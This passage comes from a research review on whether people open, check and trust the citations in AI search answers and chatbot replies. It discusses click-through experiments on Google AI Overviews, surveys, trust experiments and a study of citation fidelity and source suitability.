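Warren and colleagues left out the publishers' names, partly to avoid triggering participants' existing biases, and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants said they found it hard to trust evidence without knowing its source. They tried to guess the source from the format and language, and often took statistics as a sign of a respectable publisher. This is a particularly weak form of vertical reading, since anyone can put numbers in a document.

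More detailed evidence can also make people warier without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) introduces a tool that splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches them with claims and evidence from scientific papers, and lists relevant claims the answer left out. In each of two tasks, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited an AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration. They used this tool for one task and, for the other, a simpler version that showed the source passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

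Participants' average trust in the AI was lower with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the simpler version (4.22). Yet they kept about as much of the AI's draft with either version, and the number of clicks on evidence did not differ significantly. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Answers to new questions took about 90 seconds, and some people may have lacked the time or patience to act on their doubts. The researchers excluded another 12 people, some of whom said delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The small sample could also have hidden a modest change in editing.

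### Publisher labels and tips

Labels take less effort to use than quoted evidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Depending on their group, participants saw source icons beneath the answer, an indication of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither.

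People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer affected their trust. Since participants saw only a static image, the experiment could not measure whether icons lead people to open sources or search elsewhere. In separate interviews, eight AI users aged 16 to 29 preferred quoted excerpts because these took less effort to check than a link.

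The icons identified sources without rating them. Some search results carry labels that suggest quality, such as "Fact Checked" or "Highly Cited." *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) points out that these labels rarely come with an explanation of their origin or meaning. "Highly Cited" might indicate careful reporting or only a popular story, and accepting the label does not tell a reader who publishes the page.

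None of these layouts or labels has been shown to prompt lateral reading, and most of the experiments could not have detected it. He and Liu recorded what people did inside the assistant. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to discourage outside research. The NASA participants worked with four papers chosen by the researchers.

Two other experiments encouraged people to check other sources. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) placed a chatbot beside search results to coach people in strategies such as lateral reading. Each of the 261 participants answered a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group saw ordinary results, a second also saw an AI-written overview with a deliberately wrong answer, and a third had the same kind of overview plus the coach. The coach did not significantly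 improve people's answers or make them search more, partly because time spent chatting left less time for exploring the results.

Short tips had a larger effect on searching. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Seek and You Shall Find*, tested a sidebar of tips with 170 people using ordinary search results, without an AI answer. The tips appeared at particular moments; for example, anyone who had not opened a result within 20 seconds of their first search saw a reminder that snippets can leave out important context. People with the tips opened an average of 2.64 results, compared with 1.30 without them, and made 1.96 searches instead of 1.12. About 73 percent answered correctly in both groups.

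One tip recommended lateral reading, by which Bink and colleagues meant comparing results and cross-checking claims. Those are forms of corroboration, and the counts of searches and opened pages do not show whether anyone researched a publisher. The suggested searches were about the medical question, with added terms such as "systematic review." A sidebar could also suggest searching for the publisher's name, but neither experiment tested that.

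## How often people open the cited pages in everyday use

In most of the layout experiments, people clicked few sources, but researchers had set the tasks. People might check more when a question matters to them, or less when nobody is watching. The best evidence from everyday use concerns Google's AI Overviews, because researchers have installed software in volunteers' browsers to record each search and what the person did next. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers have relied more on surveys.

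### A field experiment that hid AI Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that records searches and clicks and can change what Google displays. They recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked their recent history to exclude people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 entered the experiment.

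Each participant was to keep the extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned 396 people to see Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's conversational interface, whenever they searched. More than 95 percent of the people in each of the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

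The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one. They released the paper in April 2026 and revised it in June, which changed the main figures only slightly:

| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search (April) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
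| Clicks to outside websites per search (June) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click (April) | 72% | 54% |
| Searches with no such click (June) | 73% | 54% |

In the June version, Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8 percent and increased the share of searches with no such click by 34.5 percent. These figures exclude clicks on advertisements, which did not change significantly. Among searches with at least one click to an outside website, the average works out to about 1.4 clicks with the Overview and 1.3 without it. Overviews therefore seem to affect whether people leave Google, but not how many sites they visit once they do.

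Two checks support the idea that the Overviews caused the drop. When Google produced no Overview for the extension to hide, clicks per search were about the same in both groups (0.63 and 0.66). After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks fell among people who now saw Overviews and rose among those who no longer did.

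Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google places more than 80 percent of them. Hiding these top Overviews raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding Overviews further down made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Because Google decides where an Overview goes, the experiment cannot separate the effect of its position from that of the question. People may have wanted to visit a website anyway when they asked the questions for which Google placed the Overview lower.

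When an Overview at the top of the page disappeared, clicks on the first ordinary result rose the most, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. The gains came mainly from searches for information, which made up 71 percent of the total. Clicks did not change significantly in searches for a particular website or for something to buy or do, though there were fewer of these searches.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found what they needed. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 whether or not people had seen Overviews. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Agarwal acknowledged that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the end of two weeks. Agarwal and Sen did not test whether either group found correct answers.

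Across all searches, the AI Mode group averaged 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen counted an entire AI Mode conversation as one search, even if it included several questions, so the drop per question may be larger. They call the comparison exploratory because many people left the AI Mode group by uninstalling the extension or adding another one that restored ordinary results.

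People who stayed in AI Mode rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower and the quality of information 1.15 points lower than people who saw Google as usual. Those who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the full group's ratings might have been worse. The departures could also have exaggerated the drop in clicks. Among people who saw Overviews, those more comfortable with AI tools clicked less, and such people may have been more willing to stay in AI Mode.

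### How few clicks reach the cited pages

The experiment's main figures count clicks on any outside website, whether it is a source cited in the Overview or an ordinary search result. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, reports that links inside the Overviews received about 7 percent of outside clicks on searches with an Overview, and Agarwal and Sen elsewhere put the share at about 8 percent. At 0.37 clicks per search, this is roughly three clicks on a cited link per 100 such searches.

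Pew Research Center's earlier *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that people opened cited sources even less often. It used browsing data that 900 American adults shared for March 2025. They clicked a cited source on 1 percent of their visits to results pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

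Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the same browsing data and found that the drop in clicks remained after they adjusted for the wording of the search and for differences between people. They make no causal claim, because searches that produce a summary may differ in other ways from those that don't. Google raised a similar objection, PPC Land reported, calling the method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. Agarwal and Sen have since answered much of that objection for clicks in general by using random assignment. They found a 40 percent drop, close to the 47 percent difference in Pew's figures.

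The 1 percent figure needs more caution because Pew inferred clicks from browsing records. It had the addresses of the pages people visited, and in April it reran their March searches. If the next page a person had visited matched a link in the new results, Pew counted a click. This method would miss a click if the link had disappeared by April or came after the first three sources in the summary, or if the person had opened something else first. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which would raise the figure.

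These choices may also help explain why Pew found so much less clicking overall. In Pew's data, about 9 percent of visits to pages with a summary led to a click on any link, compared with 27 percent of searches with an Overview in the experiment. Pew included repeat visits in its total, counting 91,121 visits for 68,879 different searches. The experiment also recorded every click, and its participants used the web often enough to pass the history check.

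Sen told Seufert that the share of clicks that came from inside Overviews, 7 or 8 percent, was higher than what Pew had reported. The rate per search was higher, at about three in 100 compared with Pew's one in 100. But Sen's figure is a share of clicks, while Pew's 1 percent is a share of visits. Of the clicks Pew identified on pages with a summary, about 11 percent went to a cited source. Pew rounded its figures, so the real share could be several points higher or lower, but there is no clear sign that it was smaller than in the experiment.

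A small usability study reported much higher percentages, but they were percentages of users rather than searches. For Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk tracked 70 Americans through eight set searches, six of which produced an Overview. Goodwin reports in *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* that 7.4 percent of the 27 desktop users (two people) and 19 percent of the 42 mobile users (eight people) clicked a citation.

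Each person had six chances to be counted. If the two desktop users clicked once each, they produced two clicks from 162 Overviews. The eight mobile users would have produced eight clicks from 252. Converted in this way, the three studies look much more alike:

| Study | Reported figure | Clicks on cited links per 100 Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 1% of visits | About 1 |
| Agarwal and Sen | 7 to 8% of outside clicks | About 3 |
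| Growth Memo, desktop | 7.4% of people | At least 1.2 |
| Growth Memo, mobile | 19% of people | At least 3.2 |

The figures in the last two rows are minimums because some people may have clicked more than once. With so few people, the gap between desktop and mobile could easily be due to chance. The gap matters mainly because Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop users. Radsch suggests that the loss of clicks would be worse on phones, but the usability study doesn't support this for cited links.

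Half of the participants in that study scrolled through less than about a third of an Overview, so many may never have seen the links attached to its later sentences.

Pew's panelists who saw any AI summaries ran an average of about 24 such searches in the month. If they opened a cited page in 1 percent of those searches, each would do so about once every four months on average. In the experiment, people who saw Overviews made about 16 outside clicks from those searches in two weeks, and roughly one of those clicks would have been on a citation. Even at this higher rate, someone who sees several Overviews a day opens a cited source only occasionally.

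### What people say they click

Surveys give a very different impression. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Just over half had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Of those, 33 percent said they always or often clicked the links in these answers, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never.

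The Reuters Institute describes these survey responses as broadly in line with Pew's tracking data, but the two are hard to reconcile for links inside the summary. Even if people who said "always" or "often" clicked a link in only one AI answer in four, and nobody else ever clicked, the overall rate would be about 8 percent, assuming everyone saw a similar number of answers. That is well above the one to three percent in the browsing records.

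Some of the gap may come from how people understood the question. Someone who reads an AI answer and then opens an ordinary result could reasonably remember having clicked through, and the experiment recorded outside clicks after 27 percent of searches with an Overview. People also remember routine searches unreliably and may prefer to describe themselves as careful. A few frequent clickers could remember their habits accurately, but if a third of all users clicked often, the records would show more clicks than they do.

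Among people who trusted AI search answers, 46 percent said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted the answers. If people clicked mainly to check answers they doubted, the second group should click more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use links mostly to learn more about a topic, but it also allows that clicking might create trust, because readers find that the page matches the answer.

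Agarwal and Sen's click records suggest the opposite. When Overviews were visible, participants with higher trust in AI information made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than those with lower trust. When Overviews were hidden, the difference almost disappeared. These results don't directly contradict the survey, since the experiment counted clicks to any website and asked about AI information in general. But they are a reason not to assume that the survey's pattern describes what trusting users actually do.

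Click-through rates for chatbots also depend on whether a survey counts all respondents or only those who use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4 percent of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, 42 percent always or often clicked through, according to Press Gazette.

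In the same survey, 51 percent of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted more detail, compared with 59 percent of people who clicked from search engines. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. This is some of the clearest evidence that at least a few people click to check an answer, although it comes from people with an unusually strong interest in news. A third of chatbot news users also said they had asked a chatbot how reliable a source was. Asking about the publisher is close to lateral reading, but the assistant still selects the evidence.

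The polling company Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative sample in Britain for the AOP, a publishers' association. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 percent for AI Mode.

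The similarity between these percentages and the experiment's 27 percent of searches with an outside click means little, because Ipsos counted people who said they would click a media link, while Agarwal and Sen counted searches that led to any outside website. Ipsos also found that an Overview made people 18 percent less likely to click through to a source, less than half the drop in the experiment. People may not realize how much an answer at the top of the page changes what they do.

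Reeves argues that habit makes people less likely to leave AI Mode. About a quarter of people who used it monthly finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40 percent of daily users. But people who are content with its answers are also more likely to use it every day, so the comparison can't show that frequent use changed their behavior. Publishers have a commercial interest in Reeves's interpretation, since they lose money when readers don't visit their sites.

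### Lost clicks and lost checks

Publishers lose a visitor with every lost click, but the effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs depends on what they would have done on the page. Without an AI Overview, someone who wanted to know who won Euro 2024 might have opened the first result, read the score and left without judging whether the publisher was reliable. If an Overview gives the same score, that person skips the page but does no less checking.

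Many of the clicks lost in the experiment could be of this kind. They came mainly from searches for information, and the first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Opening the first result doesn't show careful selection, and the fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study often skipped it.

Simple questions may need no check. Many news outlets reported the Euro 2024 score, for example, and a mistake about it wouldn't matter to most readers. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, many people said they verified AI answers on subjects such as health and politics but relied on them for less important matters. If they do as they say, an average across all searches will understate how often people check answers on important subjects. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen reported clicks on cited links by subject, so their browsing records cannot confirm this.

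Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has answered concerns about lost clicks by saying that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks," in which people open a page and quickly leave. Agarwal and Sen tested this claim in the June version of their paper. With or without Overviews, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page, and about 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity. Time spent on the sites did not differ significantly either.

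If Overviews had mainly removed worthless visits, the group without them should have had more short visits. Overviews would have prevented about 40 percent of that group's clicks, so a large difference in quality should have been visible. The result counts against Google's explanation on these measures, but Agarwal and Sen could not see what happened later, such as whether a visit led to a purchase.

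But readers can engage with a page without checking it, and a very good check may include a short visit. Checker C's eight-second first visit to the American College of Pediatricians' page would have counted as a bounce if he had not returned later. A historian who spent several minutes studying the page's references would have counted as an engaged reader. A quick return to the results page is just as hard to interpret, since the reader may have been disappointed or wanted a second source.

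The click records are most informative about support checks, in which a reader checks whether a cited page contains what an Overview attributes to it. This usually requires opening the page, unless a preview shows the relevant passage. People click one to three times per 100 Overviews, so that is close to an upper limit on how often they make these checks straight after reading. The true number is probably lower, because many people click for more detail rather than to compare the page with the answer.

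Readers could also reach a cited page through the ordinary results, since most of the sites in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied also appeared there. Pew counted such a visit as a click on the summary if the address matched one of the summary's first three links, and still found a click rate of only 1 percent. Unless Pew's method missed most of these visits, they do not add many uncounted checks of whether a cited page supports the summary.

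Lateral reading and corroboration do not require a click on the citation. Suppose someone reads an Overview about humidifiers, notices the Home Air Council's name and searches for it. The reader sees from a headline on the results page that manufacturers fund the council, and stops there. Both searches would count as ending without a click, although the reader has learned the most important fact about the source.

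Some people stop at the summary, at least for the moment. In Pew's data, 26 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary ended the browsing session, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one. The 26 percent includes people who left the browser for as little as five seconds, perhaps to ask a chatbot the same question.

Agarwal and Sen also compared the total number of searches, which should include any searches about publishers. People who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and those with hidden Overviews ran about five fewer. The margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so the experiment could not have detected a change of a few lateral searches per person. The extension recorded which searches people made. Counting how often they looked up a publisher soon after an Overview cited it would directly measure lateral reading in everyday use, but Agarwal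 and Sen have not reported such a measure.

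## How citations change trust when nobody opens them

People rarely open cited links, so most citations can influence readers only by being visible. A link may reassure readers who never open it by making the answer look researched. A 17-year-old told Warren and colleagues that with a link, "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research." References to real journals similarly reassured several historians about the American College of Pediatricians.

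In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people who used the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel they needed to check them. Two larger experiments have measured how much trust citations add.

### Real and random citations

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific in March 2024. Each person typed ten questions of their own into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and cut the answers to three sentences. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The website, not ChatGPT, supplied the citations by searching Google for the text of the answer and using the top results.

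Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones taken from other participants' questions. Every citation appeared as a small number that showed its web address only when someone hovered over it. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. The effect was modest, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied.

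Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Given how much the ratings varied, a gap that small could easily be chance.

Random citations lowered trust by an average of 0.27 points. This is puzzling because they looked the same as relevant ones until someone hovered over them, which participants did for only about one answer in ten. Trust in those answers would have had to fall by more than two points to explain the average loss, but answers whose random citations people had checked still had an average trust rating of 7.55. Part of the loss may come from chance differences between the groups or their questions. The regression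 also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Trust as a decision not to monitor

Ding and colleagues interpret their results using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less, which they call "anti-monitoring." For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch.

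On this account, being able to check citations should raise trust, even if nobody does. People who do check should tend to trust the answer less, because they check when they have doubts. Ding and colleagues also draw on social proof, the tendency to take other people's approval as a sign of quality. A citation suggests that someone outside the company supports the answer.

The experiment counted hovering over a citation as checking it. By that measure, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one, and they checked citations in 193 of 1,976 answers. As the account predicts, people who gave lower trust ratings checked more. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citations (7.55 and 7.73).

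But participants chose whether to check, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. Doubt may have led them to check, as the anti-monitoring account holds. An irrelevant web address may instead have caused the doubt, or a strange answer may have led to both the doubt and the checking. To separate these explanations, a study would need to ask a randomly chosen group to check and compare its ratings with everyone else's.

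The first prediction needs a better test too, because people would also trust cited answers more if links simply looked impressive. An experiment could compare links people can open with references they can't, but Ding and colleagues did not make this comparison.

The researchers expected trust in later answers to fall after people checked a random citation, but found no significant change.

### A larger experiment with links

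Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence that links raise trust. They preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Their 4,927 American participants broadly matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. In March and April 2024, each participant read answers to the same nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime.

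Google's generative search wrote all the answers. One group saw only the text, and other groups saw the same text with links, colored highlighting, ratings from other users or an explanation of how the system worked. Another group saw the text formatted as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not created it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

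| Difference from the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With confidence highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of the system | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| As an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point. This tiny effect is probably real, since randomly reshuffling people among the groups produced an effect as large only about 3 percent of the time.

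For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also replaced one link with a bad one in the answers some participants saw. Five of the bad links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, which was not a significant difference. This supports the claim that wrong or invented links can raise trust. However, each altered answer had only one bad link, so the experiment did not test answers in which every link was false.

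Most participants probably never discovered the bad links. People who saw links made only about one extra click for every three answers, counting clicks anywhere on the page. They did react to information they could read at a glance. When an answer said that few users had found such information helpful, trust was 0.21 points lower than when it said that most had.

Links can make a wrong answer more convincing. Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation wrongly included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher spending and lower tax rates. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation," so the title alone could have alerted a careful reader. Links still raised trust significantly for this question, one of only three for which they did.

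### Less trust in AI than in ordinary search

Li and Aral also found that people trusted generated search less than ordinary search on average, which suggests they don't just accept AI answers blindly. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from the layout or from what participants believed about AI's role. People were also less willing to share the answer when they thought AI had written it.

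However, the difference in trust was only 0.04 points and failed the reshuffling test, in which chance alone produced a gap that large about 27 percent of the time. The result for sharing was stronger, since chance produced a gap as large as the one observed only 2.4 percent of the time. The "ordinary search" group also saw a single passage in a box, without the usual list of competing results, so the experiment does not compare AI answers with a full results page.

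Links raised trust about twice as much as the AI label lowered it. People may therefore start out slightly wary of an AI answer and become less wary when they see links, without learning anything more about its accuracy.

### Highlighting and other signs of doubt

Assistants can also show how confident they are. In Li and Aral's experiment, green highlighting meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colors and others only orange. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low.

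The experiment can't show this for high confidence, because nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the two-color answers scored almost the same as answers without highlighting, and the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the drop. Some of that drop was reasonable, since Li and Aral used orange for claims where they had found conflicting evidence.

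Warren and colleagues tested high- and low-confidence messages separately in their experiment with chatbot screenshots. People rated answers with a high-confidence message 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost the same amount. The researchers had assigned the messages without regard to correctness, yet the messages affected accuracy ratings about as much as correctness did.

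Confidence information can also take the place of checking. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Similarly, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in a large experiment that showing uncertainty about the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They said they relied on the AI more, although they did not agree with it more often. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words did increase agreement.

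People may be more likely to check a source when the answer admits doubt. In a 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave participants quiz answers with either a relevant or an unrelated citation. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants opened the source 30 percent of the time when the answer was stated plainly and 70 percent when it began with "I'm not sure."

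Participants accepted 58 percent of the answers they checked when the citation was relevant and 16 percent when it was unrelated. When the AI said "I'm not sure," acceptance fell by 10 percentage points for answers with an unrelated citation and by about 7 for those with a relevant one. The study had only six participants, so the difference between those reductions means little. The large rise in checking is worth testing with more participants. Perhaps a brief expression of doubt prompts people to look at the source, while a detailed display is something they consult instead.

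### When sources reduced mistakes

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most important contrary evidence. In this preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some suggestions came with an explanation, three links, or both. All the links led to real, relevant pages, which were generally accurate even when Theta was wrong.

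| When Theta was wrong | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with it | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in their final answer (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Participants likely to ask a follow-up question | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Adding links to answers without explanations reduced agreement by 10 percentage points when Theta was wrong and raised it by 6 when Theta was right. If links worked only as a sign of reliability, agreement should have risen in both cases. But overreliance was still common. People accepted wrong answers with both an explanation and links almost as often as wrong answers with neither, and most assistants do explain their answers.

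Links also made people more confident after a wrong suggestion and less likely to ask another question. Participants rated their confidence in their own final answers, and some of them had correctly rejected Theta's suggestion. But more than two-thirds of the final answers in the links-only condition were wrong, so much of the extra confidence was probably misplaced.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time if they opened a link, 24.2 percent if they had links but opened none, and 19.5 percent if they had no links. The small advantage of people who had links but didn't open them over people who had none is hard to interpret, because those who already suspected the right answer may have felt less need to check.

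Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also found that information about sources could direct trust toward better answers. They asked 21 crowd workers which answer in each pair they trusted more, then asked again after adding accurate information about where each answer came from or what it left out. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing this information and in 165 afterward.

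The added information sometimes included an explicit warning that the weaker answer had no traceable source, which is much clearer than the warnings assistants usually give. Six workers made 60 percent of the comparisons. Some workers ignored sources when a question was a matter of opinion, and many preferred a weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

These results are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues and of Li and Aral. Links can raise trust in an answer even when nobody opens them, and they can also help people reject a wrong answer if the linked pages are accurate and some people read them. How much unopened links raise trust is still uncertain. Warren and colleagues ran their experiment in June 2025, more than a year after the other two, and found that source icons did not significantly raise trust. People may have become used to citations by then, or icons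 in a screenshot may be less persuasive than working links.

### When it is reasonable to trust a cited answer

Trusting an unopened citation can be reasonable. Nobody has time to check every reference, and people rely on footnotes in an encyclopedia because careful editors tend to include them. Participants in these experiments may have applied this everyday rule in a setting where researchers had deliberately made it unreliable.

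Trusting an answer more because it has citations makes sense only if correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to have them. Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time and adds citations to 90 percent of its correct answers but only 45 percent of its wrong ones. An answer with citations is then right about 89 percent of the time, and the reader should trust it more. If the assistant instead adds citations to 95 percent of its correct answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, an answer with citations is right about 81 percent of the time, so the reader has almost no reason to trust it more.

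AI Overviews are close to the second case. Every Overview in Xu and colleagues' data whose links were counted had at least one link, so readers cannot tell a good Overview from a bad one just by seeing that it has a link. Links may be more informative in a chatbot that searches the web for only some questions, if searching makes its answers more accurate.

The increase in trust should also match the increase in accuracy. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, citations added so little trust that even a small gain in accuracy might justify it. Trust also barely changed when a link was bad, which is a stronger objection because a reader who trusts all citations equally will trust answers with poor ones too much.

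Cited pages also need to come from suitable publishers and support the answer, but Amani and colleagues found that the link beside a claim often doesn't support it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Expert reviewers objected to a cited source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Some of those answers were fluent and relevant, so readers couldn't tell from the text alone that there was a problem with a source.

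Finally, someone has to check the sources. A customer can trust a mechanic without watching because a bad repair soon becomes obvious and other customers complain, but a wrong answer about humidifiers and colds may never have a visible consequence. Even if only 1 percent of readers open a link, thousands of people could check a popular answer, but their checks help others only if they report mistakes and the company corrects them.

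Checks by other readers also help less when the assistant gives each person different sources, as ChatGPT often does. One reader may find a bad citation to a page that the next reader never sees.

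## Whether trust in a passage differs from trust in its publisher

Snippet-level trust means believing a passage as displayed, regardless of who published the cited page. Source-level trust means believing it because of a judgment about the publisher. Someone who reads that a humidifier cuts colds by 40 percent, finds the figure convincing and ignores the link shows snippet-level trust. Someone who believes the same sentence because the link leads to a national health agency shows source-level trust, and might have rejected it if the link had led to a humidifier shop.

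Trusting either a passage or its publisher can mislead readers. An AI search answer can misreport a good page or accurately report a poor one. Comparing the answer with the cited page can expose misreporting, and lateral reading can expose a poor source, but neither check finds relevant pages that the answer left out.

### A good page misreported and a poor page reported well

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of each fault. One question, from a medical site, was what "significant" would have to mean for 99 percent of people with Covid-19 to have no significant illness. GPT-5 answered that about 99.4 percent did not die, and linked to a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC is a suitable source, but the page does not contain the 99.4 percent figure.

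Another question was why people should avoid exercise after giving blood. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that they were more likely to feel dizzy, tired or faint, and to bleed or bruise. It linked to a fitness app's blog, which contains almost the same sentence. The citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the answer, although a fitness company's blog is a weak source for medical advice.

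The Covid-19 example is somewhat ambiguous. The CDC page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so about 0.6 percent of infected people died and 99.4 percent survived. GPT-5's figure does not appear on the page, but a reader could confirm it by doing the division. Seo and colleagues recognize that the model calculated the figure, yet they put the citation in their lowest category, "fabricated."

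### Counting both faults in the same citations

To measure how often these faults occur, Seo and colleagues built a collection called CiteTrace. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and gave each one to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The models produced 112,000 answers between March 26 and April 9, 2026, containing about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and dropped citations they could not assess, which left 761,495. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, judged all of them.

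To measure fidelity, the AI judge compared the cited text with the page. A citation failed if the page did not contain the main claim or had only loosely related material, and 30.6 percent failed. Sentences that exaggerated their source or reversed its meaning still passed. Counting these as failures would raise the rate to 38.8 percent. The humidifier answer, which dropped the condition about dry air, would probably have passed.

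To assess suitability, the judge sorted pages by subject and by type of publisher, such as an official institution, a news outlet, a blog or a company. The researchers had scored each combination from 1 to 5, and panels of specialists broadly agreed with those scores. For example, a blog scores 1 on medicine but 4 on everyday life, while a forum scores 5 on programming. Of all citations, 27.1 percent failed by scoring 1 or 2, and 5.1 percent failed a separate test of whether the page's purpose suited the question, as when a factual question led to an advertisement. Some citations failed more than one test.

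The models that did well on fidelity tended to do badly on suitability. GPT-5 took 42 percent of its citations from official institutions and 5 percent from blogs and social media. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the shares were 13 and 32 percent.

| Share of citations | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on fidelity | 42.3% | 12.3% |
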